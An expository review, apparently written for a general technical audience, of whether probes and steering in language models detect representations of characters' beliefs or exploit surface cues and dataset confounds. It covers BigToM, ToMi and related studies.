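# Surface cues and dataset confounds in probes for theory-of-mind representations

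## What a belief probe measures, and three views of what it finds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and use them to predict what those people will do. Large language models can answer many questions about what a character in a story thinks, and some researchers have looked inside the models for what produces the answers. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a story and predicts whether a statement is true according to a character. Such probes can do much better than chance, but researchers dispute what this shows, because a classifier can predict the right label without tracking anyone's belief.

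Correct answers from the model itself similarly don't show how it computed them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two claims that often go under the same name: that a model gives the answers people give, and that it computes them the way people do. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal or a child passes by touching its own forehead when its reflection has a red dot there. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot would also pass, but without recognising itself. Probing is meant to provide evidence about the computation as well as the answers, but a probe may also pass its test without detecting a representation of belief.

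### The false-belief task

The stories used in probing derive from an experiment that psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised for children in 1983. In the version that later became standard, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the chocolate when she comes back. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, while younger children tend to say the box, where the chocolate really is.

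The task uses a false belief because one can often predict what somebody will do from the state of the world alone. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this reasoning to a 1978 debate about chimpanzees, in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made the point. If the chocolate had stayed in the basket, a child could expect Sally to look there simply because that is where the chocolate is. Once Anne has moved it, Sally's belief no longer matches the facts, and only a child who goes by that belief predicts correctly where she will look.

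A false-belief story isn't enough on its own, because a child who missed the move would also say "the basket". Experimenters also need a true-belief version, in which Sally watches Anne move the chocolate and the right answer changes to the box. A reader can't get both stories right by always naming the chocolate's current location or always naming its original one.

Bloom and German nonetheless wanted psychologists to stop treating the task as the test of theory of mind. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also have trouble with a similar task that involves no beliefs, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. They may fail both tasks because they struggle to set aside the way things are now, whether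 the outdated version is in a person's mind or in a photograph. The same doubt about what the task measures applies when it is given to language models.

### BigToM and the story of Noor

A probe needs hundreds of labelled stories, far more than psychologists ever wrote. The best-known results are based on BigToM, a dataset that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They started with a causal template, a list of slots in a fixed order. The protagonist is in some situation and has a desire. She perceives an object in a certain state (the percept) and forms a belief about it. Then an event changes the object's state, and another sentence specifies whether she perceives the event. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write one sentence per slot. Their prompt required the event to push the object into "another extreme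 state" without any mention of the protagonist. They then assembled the sentences into stories.

The dataset has 200 filled templates with 25 conditions drawn from each, for a total of 5,000 test items. Some conditions state the protagonist's initial belief, and others leave the reader to infer it. Some ask what she believes, and others ask what she will do. In the control conditions, an irrelevant event replaces the relevant one. For example, a musician starts playing and nobody touches the milk. Most of what follows concerns the "forward belief" condition, where the reader must infer what the protagonist now believes from what she perceived.

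Noor, a barista in a busy coffee shop, fills a pitcher with oat milk to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The two versions are otherwise word-for-word the same.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), whose probing study shaped much of the later debate, turned this pair into four items by putting one of two statements after each story. They left out the sentence that states Noor's initial belief. Each item has two labels. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label records whether it is true according to the facts of the story.

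| Version | Statement after the story | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | false | true |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | true | false |

The statements do not mention Noor, and the text does not specify whose point of view the model should take. The researchers attach both labels to the same input, so any difference between a probe for Noor's belief and a probe for the facts comes from the labels.

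BigToM is carefully built as a test of what models answer. Two of its creators checked 100 of the templates; one judged that about 92% of the items followed the assigned structure, the other 96%. Human raters found the stories clearer and less ambiguous than those of an earlier crowd-sourced dataset. Gandhi and colleagues concede that the items tend to have similar syntax, which they treat as a limit on diversity and propose to fix by paraphrasing. This uniformity is mostly an advantage when comparing a model's answers across conditions, because it isolates the inference under test, but it is more of a worry when training a classifier on the stories, because the classifier could easily learn the shared frame.

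### How researchers train a probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The vector that a layer or head produces at a token is called an activation. Zhu and colleagues measured activations at the last token of each story because the heads can draw on the whole text there.

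They worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. They ran it on each story with its added statement, asked no question, and recorded the output of every attention head at the final token. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer yields $L \times H$ vectors per item. To each vector they attached the item's protagonist label or oracle label, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. Then, for every head separately and for each label, they fitted a logistic regression:

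$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the label is "true". Anything above one half counts as a prediction of "true". Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training items as small as possible:

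$$\mathcal{L}(w, b) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - \hat{y}_i) \right]$$

The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through the space of activations, with "true" items on one side and "false" items on the other, and $w$ points from one side to the other.

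The relevant score is the probe's accuracy on held-out items, which were not used to fit it. The four Noor items in BigToM share nearly all their words, so a fair split puts all four in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test set would include a story nearly identical to one in the training set.

Chance accuracy is 50% for each label, because each is true in two rows of the table above and false in the other two. A probe that had learned only the facts of the story would also score 50% on the protagonist label, because the two labels agree in two rows and disagree in the other two. It would get every true-belief item right and every false-belief item wrong. An average can hide that pattern, so it helps that Zhu and colleagues report accuracy for the two versions separately. They also trained a probe to predict both labels at once. Chance for that probe is 25%, because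 it chooses among four combinations that each appear once in the table.

These figures apply to a single probe picked in advance. A researcher who trains one probe per head and reports the best will find some heads above 50% by luck. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure over 100 random splits of the data and tested the ten best heads against a threshold of 75%, correcting for multiple tests.

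### Why decodability is a weak claim

If a probe predicts the protagonist label well on stories it wasn't trained on, the label is decodable from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this finding as coarse and correlational. A probe fits whatever predicts the label, so if something else in the data correlates with the label, the probe can use that instead, and its accuracy will look the same.

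A family wants to know whether its dog can tell friends from strangers. They invite some of each, and the dog barks at every stranger and at no friend. But the friends, who know the house, all came in by the back door, while the strangers all came to the front. The door is a *surface cue*, something the dog can pick up without recognising anyone. The strangers' consistent use of the front door is a *confound*, a regularity of the test that ties the cue to the right answer. If the dog barks at whoever comes in at the front, it is taking a *shortcut*. To find out, the family has to send a friend to the front door, because more visitors who followed the same pattern would get the same response whether or not the dog recognised them.

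A surface cue in a story is a feature of its wording, template or order of events. A confound occurs when a cue is correlated with the label across the dataset, and a probe takes a shortcut when it relies on that cue instead of the mental state. The language model can also take shortcuts when it answers questions, but that is a separate problem, because a probe may use a cue that doesn't affect the model's answers.

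Even without a confound, a probe can decode a label that the model hasn't inferred. A reader can work out the label from the text about Noor, so any activation that preserved the full wording would contain the label in principle, and a powerful enough classifier could extract it by doing the reasoning itself. Researchers prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can do little reasoning, so when one succeeds, the model must have done more of the inference already. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy went up overall. They took this as a sign that some heads encode beliefs in a more complex form, but it could equally mean that the larger probe did more of the inference. Researchers can test how much a probe can learn on its own by giving it arbitrary labels, as in control tasks.

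Decodability also does not show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by altering the activations and observing the effect on the output. Low probe accuracy is ambiguous too, because the probe may have been too simple for the form in which the model stores the property.

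### Three views

On the first view, the model computes what a character believes and represents it separately from what is true in the story, and probes detect this representation. Zhu and colleagues defend a version of this view. On the second view, probes detect surface cues and would lose their accuracy if the wording, template or order of events no longer predicted the label. On the third view, probes detect a variable that the model computes from the story but that is not specific to minds, such as whether a statement fits an outdated version of events or the current one.

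Two small changes to the coffee shop story would help distinguish these views. In the first, Noor is in the storeroom during the swap, and the sentence about what she did not see is deleted. Her belief is still false, so a probe that reads beliefs should still work, as should one that reads a contrast with reality, but a probe that depended on the deleted words should not. In the second, Noor is replaced by a photograph of the pitcher's contents list, taken before the swap. A probe for outdated information should still work, but a probe for beliefs should have nothing to find, because no one is left in the story who could be mistaken.

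A system that can handle either the photograph or the barista may not be able to handle both. Bloom and German report, for example, that older autistic children pass the photograph task while failing the false-belief task. Whether a language model can also handle one without the other is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between models, or between two heads of the same model.

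## The view that models represent characters' beliefs

Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct BigToM's forward-belief stories, each followed by a question and two possible answers. The model chose correctly in 95% of the true-belief versions but in only 33% of the false-belief versions, where guessing would give 50%. In the false-belief versions, it mostly chose the answer that matched the facts. This could suggest that Mistral doesn't represent what the characters believe.

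Zhu and colleagues think the model represents Noor's belief separately from the facts, but that its representation of the facts is much stronger and tends to determine its answer. As this view predicts, they report that a probe can recover Noor's belief even from a model that answers wrongly about it, and that boosting the right part of the activations corrects the answers.

### Two perspectives in one model

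Many of Mistral's attention heads predict the oracle label accurately. They occur in all but the initial layers, and the best are in the middle. The protagonist label is much harder to find. Most heads do no better than guessing, but one group in the middle layers exceeds 80% on held-out items. That figure comes from a single split of the data. Averaged over 100 random splits, the best heads score as follows:

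| Label | Best head, all items | True-belief items | False-belief items | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 50% |
| Protagonist | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Both at once | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

The protagonist row matters most for this view. The probe does about equally well on true-belief and false-belief items, so it can't have learned only the facts. The ten best heads for the protagonist label are all in layer 10, while the ten best for the oracle label are in layers 13 to 15, which is also consistent with two separate representations.

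Zhu and colleagues then reduced the activations of individual heads to two dimensions and plotted them. In some heads, a straight line separates true from false statements for the oracle but not for the protagonist. In others, one line separates them for the oracle and a different line for the protagonist, so the four kinds of item from the coffee shop table occupy four regions. Zhu and colleagues argue that a head of this second kind can indicate whether Noor's belief agrees with the facts. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the second model they tested, showed the same general pattern, again with a bias towards the oracle label. They suggest that this bias may explain why both models do worse on false-belief questions.

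### Decoding the type of story

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) used a different label in an earlier study, *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*. They started from recordings of single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex, where 49 of 212 neurons responded differently depending on whether a character's belief was true or false, and looked for a counterpart in four families of open models (GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon). In one of their 76 short trials, Ned photographs an apple on a tree and leaves, and the wind then blows the apple to the ground without his knowledge.

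Their probe predicted whether a trial was a true-belief or a false-belief one. It used only the activations at the tokens of the final question, which was the same in both versions of a trial, so any difference in those activations had to come from the story before it. Accuracy on held-out trials averaged 75% in models with at least 12 billion parameters and 67% in models with 7 billion or fewer. Falcon-40B had the highest accuracy, at 81%.

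As a word-level control, they also shuffled the words of each story and repeated the procedure, and average accuracy fell to 55%. A shuffled story still contains words like "unaware", so their presence alone doesn't explain the original result. But shuffling also breaks up phrases like "does not see", so a probe that relied on a short phrase would lose accuracy too. In another control, they removed the stories and left only the questions, and the accuracy of the models' own answers fell to 47%. This shows that the questions didn't give the answers away, but it doesn't test the probe.

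Jamali and colleagues' label can also be predicted from less information than the protagonist label. A reader who notices that Ned missed something can classify the trial as a false-belief one without working out where he thinks the apple is. They decoded whether a belief matches reality, though they describe the result as decoding others' beliefs.

### Size, depth and fine-tuning

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the BigToM experiment on twelve models. They probed the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, rather than individual heads. Six of the models were from Meta's Llama-2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and a "chat" version further trained on instructions and human feedback. The other six were Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one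 of them fine-tuned on instructions. Pythia's training text is public and contains no BigToM stories, so the Pythia models could not have memorised them.

The oracle label was easy to decode in every model. Accuracy reached 95% even in Pythia-70M and approached 100% within a few layers in larger models. The protagonist label usually became decodable only in the intermediate layers, and accuracy varied much more between models. It reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is nearly the same size. Bortoletto and colleagues think this is because Llama-2's training data contained nearly seven times as much text.

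Fine-tuning raised protagonist accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B. Comparing each model's best layer with the best layer of its fine-tuned version gives smaller gains of 20 points for Llama-2-7B, 11.2 for Llama-2-13B and 5 for Llama-2-70B. Curves of accuracy against model size fit the Llama-2 results almost perfectly, but each Llama-2 curve goes through only three models.

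This pattern fits the view that models represent characters' beliefs, because a representation of other people's beliefs should be harder to acquire than one of the facts, and should improve as models become more capable. But Pythia-70M's 95% on the oracle label raises a doubt about the probes. A network that small is unlikely to understand much of the story, so predicting the label may require little more than comparing the statement with the last state of the milk mentioned in the text.

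In the early layers, protagonist probes did worse than chance, which means they had learned a pattern from the training items that predicted the wrong answers on new ones. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When they cut training to fewer than ten steps for one model, the probes scored at chance. They also found that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and had raised every accuracy below 50% to 50%. Some heads that appear to be at chance in the Mistral results may therefore be below it, though this doesn't affect the heads that do well.

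### Small changes to the prompt

If a model represents what a character such as Noor believes, a few irrelevant words in the prompt shouldn't matter. Bortoletto and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, expecting two to hurt and two to help.

| Variation | What changes | Protagonist accuracy in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens precede the statement | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A statement from another story follows, such as one about a water valve | Lower in every model |
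| Time specification | The statement begins "In the end" | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | The story adds that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher |

Oracle accuracy stayed high throughout, falling only to about 95% with the misleading statement. They conclude that the models' representations of the facts are robust but their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. This brittleness is compatible with the view that models represent characters' beliefs, since a representation can be real but fragile.

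Two of the variations are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. In the misleading prompt, the unrelated statement comes last, so the probe reads the activation at the last token right after a sentence about a water valve. The information about Noor might have been available a few words earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe can still decode the oracle label after the same change. In the initial-belief prompt, the added sentence gives the right answer for every false-belief story in which Noor's belief hasn't changed, so the improvement could come from copying rather than better inference.

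It is also somewhat unclear what text the models were given. The diagram of the dataset shows bare statements like those of Zhu and colleagues ("The milk pitcher contains almond milk"), but the example prompts in the appendix begin "Noor believes". With that wording, the protagonist label is just whether the sentence is true, and the prompt cues the model to take Noor's perspective.

### Steering the answers

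To find out whether Mistral uses what the probes detect, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations while it was answering, a technique known as steering. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $h$ of each one:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction in the head's activation space, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They compared four choices of $\theta$: a random direction, the protagonist probe's direction towards "true", the oracle probe's direction away from "true", and the joint direction, which they took from the four-way probe's weights for statements that are true for the protagonist but false in fact.

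The table gives the percentage of forward-belief questions answered correctly. A story counts toward "Both" only if the model gets both the true-belief and false-belief versions right.

| Direction | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
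| Towards protagonist "true" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from oracle "true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Joint | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing Mistral's activations along the joint direction doubles its false-belief accuracy, while random directions have almost no effect. The push barely changes Mistral's results on general tests of knowledge and grammar, so the gain doesn't reflect better performance overall. Surprisingly, pushing along the direction derived from the protagonist label alone doesn't help. The researchers suggest that the model's strong representation of the facts outweighs its effect, which would explain why the joint direction also has to push against that representation.

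In Mistral, the push raises the share of stories with both versions right from 31% to 58%, so it does more than swap one fixed answer for another. In DeepSeek, the share goes from 37% to 38%, nearly the lowest value that the other two scores allow. DeepSeek improved on false-belief questions but got worse on true-belief ones, as it would if the push favoured the original state of affairs.

Some of Mistral's gain may also have little to do with beliefs. Zhu and colleagues print examples of answers that steering corrected, and in three of the first eight, the model had already named the right belief without steering. In one, a cat crushes a chef's tomatoes without his noticing. The unsteered model wrote that he believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect, but put the other option's letter before this answer. The grading counted this as a mistake, and steering corrected the letter. This example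 supports the claim that Mistral can attribute the belief, but the measured improvement overstates how much steering changed the attribution.

Bortoletto and colleagues steered without probes. For a given layer $l$, they took stories $p$, each with a positive completion $c^+$ and a negative completion $c^-$, and averaged the difference in activations over the dataset $D$:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \left[ a_l(p, c^+) - a_l(p, c^-) \right]$$

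They then added a multiple of $v_l$ to the residual stream at each token of the answer. The share of forward-belief stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91% in Llama-2-13B-chat and from 78% to 95% in Llama-2-70B. The method of Zhu and colleagues raised the 13B model's share to 59% and left the 70B model's at 78%. Vectors from the forward-belief task also improved answers on BigToM's other tasks.

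These effects are large, but some of the evidence for them is weak. Unsteered Llama-2-7B scored exactly 44% on true-belief questions, on false-belief questions and on both together, which would happen if it always picked the same letter. Steering raised its score on both to 54%, but perhaps only by making it pick that letter less consistently. Bortoletto and colleagues also take improved scores in the control condition, where the event is irrelevant, as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere. But the control scores for all twelve models are identical to the ordinary true-belief scores, both before and after steering, so the table may not describe a separate test.

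Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, applied the same kind of steering to a newer model, Google's Gemma-3-4B. Steering raised accuracy on 1,000 forward-belief scenarios from 32.5% to 46.7%. They then ran probes for 45 "cognitive actions" on the steered and unsteered activations. With steering, the readings for perceiving and valuing emotion rose, and the reading for questioning fell. They infer that emotional understanding mediates theory of mind in language models. The steering vector may instead overlap with the emotion probes' directions, without the extra emotion signal affecting the answers. They didn't train probes on protagonist or oracle labels, so their results don't show whether Gemma's activations separate the two.

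### The words that affect the joint direction

If the joint direction represents a belief, activations along it should depend on the parts of the story from which a reader would infer that belief. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral a story and measured how far the activations of the best heads pointed in the joint direction. They then computed the gradient of this measurement with respect to each token's input vector, which approximates how much a small change to that vector would affect the measurement.

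The gradient was largest at the words that describe the protagonist's desire and initial actions, the event that changes the object, and whether she perceives the event. Zhu and colleagues call these the key causal variables and argue that together they are enough to fully infer both perspectives. They also think this explains why the direction is useful for several tasks, since questions about belief and about action depend on the same variables.

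A gradient shows which words matter but not what the model does with them. The first view requires a peak at the percept sentence, but that peak doesn't distinguish it from its rivals. The two versions of a story differ only in that sentence, so anything that separates them must depend on it, whether by inference or by detecting the word "not". The peak at the desire sentence is odder, because Noor's wish to make an oat milk cappuccino has no bearing on what she thinks is in the pitcher once we know that she filled it herself. But that sentence also names oat milk, so a direction that tracks mentions of the original milk would be sensitive to it.

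### Beliefs in a grid world

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the method to models that process video. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with written descriptions, in which two coloured triangles move between three rooms. In a typical video, a yellow triangle sees a white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room itself. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. If the yellow triangle left its door open, it saw the move. If it closed the door, it should still believe that the white triangle is in the red room. The door replaces the sentence about what Noor sees, which helps if wording is a concern, but the written description also states what the yellow triangle can see.

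They probed the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion parameters, and found many accurate heads from the middle layers onwards. In their plots, the combinations of correct and incorrect perspectives form separate clusters. However, the positive examples in the false-belief items use video from the protagonist's viewpoint, while the negative examples use video from the all-seeing viewpoint. A probe can therefore separate the two classes by detecting which kind of video the model received, which is easier than detecting beliefs. In the experiments on BigToM, by contrast, each story carries both a true and a false statement.

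Their steering gains are also less impressive than they look. LLaVA's share of correct pairs rose from 0.8% to 22.0% when it had both video and text, but random guessing would give 25%. A score near zero means the model almost always names the same room in both versions, so anything that disrupted this pattern would raise the score. For Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues report 60.4% on true-belief questions and 97.4% on false-belief questions after steering, but only 31.2% of pairs with both answers correct. A single steered model with those two scores would get at least 57.8% of pairs right, so they presumably used different steering settings for different columns.

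### From the results to beliefs

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the main conclusions that proponents of this view draw from the BigToM experiments: the models keep the two perspectives separate, and the beliefs they represent affect their behavior. Neither conclusion follows from the measurements without a further premise.

Decoding the protagonist label shows that the model represents Noor's belief only if nothing else in the activations would predict the label equally well. The similar scores on true-belief and false-belief items don't rule out the possibility that the probe relies on a combination of cues, such as which milk the statement names and whether the story contains a "not" in the right place.

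Steering results support this view only if steering changes which belief the model attributes to the character. In BigToM's false-belief stories, the character believes the original state of affairs still holds, so steering the model towards the original state would produce the same correct answers. Mistral's improvement on the true-belief and false-belief versions together counts against a general bias towards the original state, but DeepSeek's result fits such a bias well.

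The trend with size and fine-tuning supports the view only if a better protagonist score reflects a better grasp of beliefs. Larger models may preserve every detail of a story more reliably at the last token, including details unrelated to minds. Testing whether beliefs are special would require an equally difficult non-mental label for the same stories.

Bortoletto and colleagues go further and call the representations structured rather than spurious, because probes failed on permuted labels and still worked on compressed activations. Their argument assumes that a probe relying on a cue in the stories would have behaved differently under those controls. They acknowledge that all their experiments used one dataset and propose repeating them on others. Finding the result in twelve models is good evidence that it isn't specific to Mistral, but all twelve were tested on the same stories, so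 a regularity in BigToM that gives away the label would be available to all of them.

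## The view that story templates and word order give the answer away

On the second view, the probes have learned to predict the protagonist label from the wording and layout of BigToM's stories instead of detecting beliefs.

The strongest argument for this view is precedent. A system trained on templated stories needs only a rule that works within the template, and such a rule can be much simpler than working out what somebody believes. Since 2017, several groups have found signs of such rules in systems that seemed to pass theory-of-mind tests, or have seen accuracy fall sharply after small changes to the stories. A probe is also a classifier trained on templated stories, so one should expect it to learn such a rule too unless somebody shows otherwise.

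Most of this evidence comes from models' answers, and extending it to probes is the weakest part of the case.

### Cues in the layout of a story

In false-belief stories, the location mentioned first is often where the mistaken character thinks the object is. For example, Ines puts the scissors in the drawer and goes to lunch, and Tom moves them to the shelf. Ines still thinks they are in the drawer, which the story mentions first. If a dataset contains only stories like this one, a reader can get every question right by always picking the first location.

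The last-mentioned location usually matches the facts, so it predicts the oracle label. It also predicts Ines's belief if she stays at her desk and watches Tom move the scissors. A careless writer can make it predict her belief in the false-belief version too. Suppose that version ends "Ines does not know that the scissors have left the drawer" and the true-belief version ends "Ines sees that the scissors are now on the shelf". In both, the last location mentioned is where Ines thinks the scissors are.

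How often a story mentions each location can also give the answer away. In a false-belief story, Pavel leaves the map in the car and walks from the car to the lake, and Ruth carries the map into the tent. The story mentions the car twice and the tent once, and Pavel thinks the map is in the car. In the true-belief version, he leaves the map in the car and holds the door of the tent open while Ruth carries it into the tent. This version mentions the tent twice and the car once, and Pavel thinks the map is in the tent.

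Story length is a cue because a character who misses an event needs a reason to miss it, which often takes an extra sentence. In the three-sentence story "Nina and Joel are in the garage. The torch is in the toolbox. Joel moves the torch to the bench," Nina knows where the torch is. If the writer adds "Nina goes indoors" before the move, the story has four sentences and Nina wrongly believes the torch is still in the toolbox. In a dataset built from these two patterns, sentence count alone distinguishes true beliefs from false ones.

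The added sentence is also a cue in itself, because only the false-belief story mentions someone leaving. A reader could look for that mention without noticing who left or when. Both cues fail if the same sentence comes at the end, so that Nina goes indoors after Joel moves the torch to the bench. The story still has four sentences and an exit, but Nina saw the move.

### The first question-answering sets

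These cues were a problem well before anyone probed a large language model. Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) tested a memory network in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* A memory network is a small model that stores each sentence of a story separately and learns which ones to use for a given question. In one experiment, they trained it on stories that state what Sally believes and ask where she searched, then tested it on stories that leave her belief unstated. The network succeeded on false-belief stories and failed on true-belief ones, the reverse of what young children do.

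The network may have learned to answer with whichever container appeared in the same sentence as Sally. In the training stories, that was always the right answer, as in "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry". In the test stories, the matching sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", and the pantry is the right answer if Sally left before Anne moved the milk but the wrong one if she stayed. Grant and colleagues inferred this rule from the errors rather than observing it directly, but it accounts for both results. Someone who looked only at the false-belief score would have concluded that the network had passed the harder test.

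Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, built a larger set with three story types and four questions about each. In the second-order type, Sally leaves, then Anne moves the milk and leaves too. Sally returns and sees where the milk is, so Anne has a false belief about what Sally believes. The table shows whether the right answer is the milk's first or second location.

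| Question | True belief: 4 sentences, no exit | False belief: 5 sentences, one exit | Second-order: 7 sentences, two exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | first | first | first |
| Where is the milk really? | second | second | second |
| Where will Sally look for it? | second | first | second |
| Where does Anne think Sally searches? | second | first | first |

The memory and reality questions are meant to check that a model knows the facts as well as the beliefs, but the first location is always the answer to the memory question, and the second to the reality question. A reader who gives the second location for everything except the memory question gets nine of the twelve combinations right. Switching to the first location on belief questions whenever someone exits raises that to eleven, or about 92%, and a reader who counts sentences can get all twelve.

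All four models that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested reached 100% accuracy when each story contained a single episode. When they inserted random sentences at test time, with a 10% chance before each original sentence, accuracy fell to between 88% and 96%. On a harder version with several episodes per story, the original memory network scored 82%, and a variant with a separate memory for each character scored 91%. Adding random sentences lowered the best model's accuracy on that version from 94% to 77%.

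The drop does not establish Nematzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that none of the models could use the meaning of the sentences, because extra sentences also make a story harder to store and search. Another of their results supports the narrower claim that success depended on the layout. When they cut the memory network's capacity from 50 sentences to 10, its accuracy on first-order questions about false-belief stories rose from 5% to 97.5%. The smaller memory could hold at most two episodes, which made the hard version almost as simple as the easy one.

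Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, examined attention in the same kind of network to explain an odd result. The network did well on the second-order question, about Anne's belief about Sally, which people find harder, but badly on the question about Sally's own belief. As the bottom row of the table suggests, the second-order question only requires the model to distinguish stories with an exit from stories without one, and the network did attend to exit sentences when answering it. The question about Sally's own belief requires it to distinguish two story types that both contain exits, and its attention hardly differed between them.

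This evidence comes from a model's internals, which is rare for this view, although attention shows which parts of the input a network draws on, not how it uses them. Burns and colleagues also relabelled the false-belief stories so that Sally would look in the second location, and the models then answered all the first-order questions correctly. This test is less convincing than it sounds, because the change makes the second location the right answer in all three story types, so the models no longer needed to classify the stories.

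### What ToMi randomised and what it left fixed

In 2019, Le, Boureau and Nickel responded with a new dataset, ToMi, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. According to *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025), they objected that such formulaic stories are a flawed way to evaluate models, especially models trained on them. If the template determines the answer, a model can answer correctly by learning the template, without tracking beliefs.

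ToMi's generator randomly picks two characters, a room, an object and two containers. Both characters enter the room, and the text gives the object's location. In the simpler branch, one character moves the object and the second character leaves, in random order. The second character has a false belief about the object's location if she leaves before the move, but not if she sees the move before leaving. In the other branch, she leaves and later enters either the original room or a different one, and the move can come before, between or after these events. The generator tracks every character's beliefs as it writes, and it discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of the three story types.

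It then adds distractors. A third character may enter and leave, and up to two sentences report that someone likes or hates an object or container. These can appear almost anywhere in the story.

| Cue | Nematzadeh and colleagues, single episode | ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | Fixed for each story type | Varies within each type |
| Exit sentence | Absent from true-belief stories | Present in every story |
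| First location mentioned | Always the original one | The original one, unless a distractor intervenes |
| Last location mentioned | Always the current one | The current one, unless a distractor intervenes |
| Number of times the object moves | Once | Once |

ToMi removes length and the mere presence of an exit as reliable cues, but it leaves the order of the locations largely intact. The object starts in one container and moves to another exactly once, so a model can still easily use position to answer questions about its original and current locations. A belief question is still a choice between the same two locations. Researchers can remove the order cue by counterbalancing which location the story mentions first. Soubki and Rambow note that Sclar and colleagues later found ToMi open to similar problems.

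One rule that still works in ToMi's simplest branch is to check whether the character leaves before the object is moved. It is debatable whether this is a shortcut. If people know whatever happens in the room they are in, a person would work out the belief mostly by comparing these two events. The rule fails when the character watches through a window or gets a phone call, but so would any account of belief that left out these ways of learning about the move. If every successful rule counts as a surface cue, the view cannot be refuted. The complaint is useful when it is about rules that ignore who was where, such as counting sentences.

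### Altered stories and large models

Large language models reopened the question because nobody had trained them specifically on these templates, though their training text might well include descriptions of the Sally-Anne task. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that recent models solved most of a set of false-belief stories, and he suggested that theory of mind had emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied the same year in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of the original stories, a person reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, or made the person unable to read, the model still predicted that she would believe the label.

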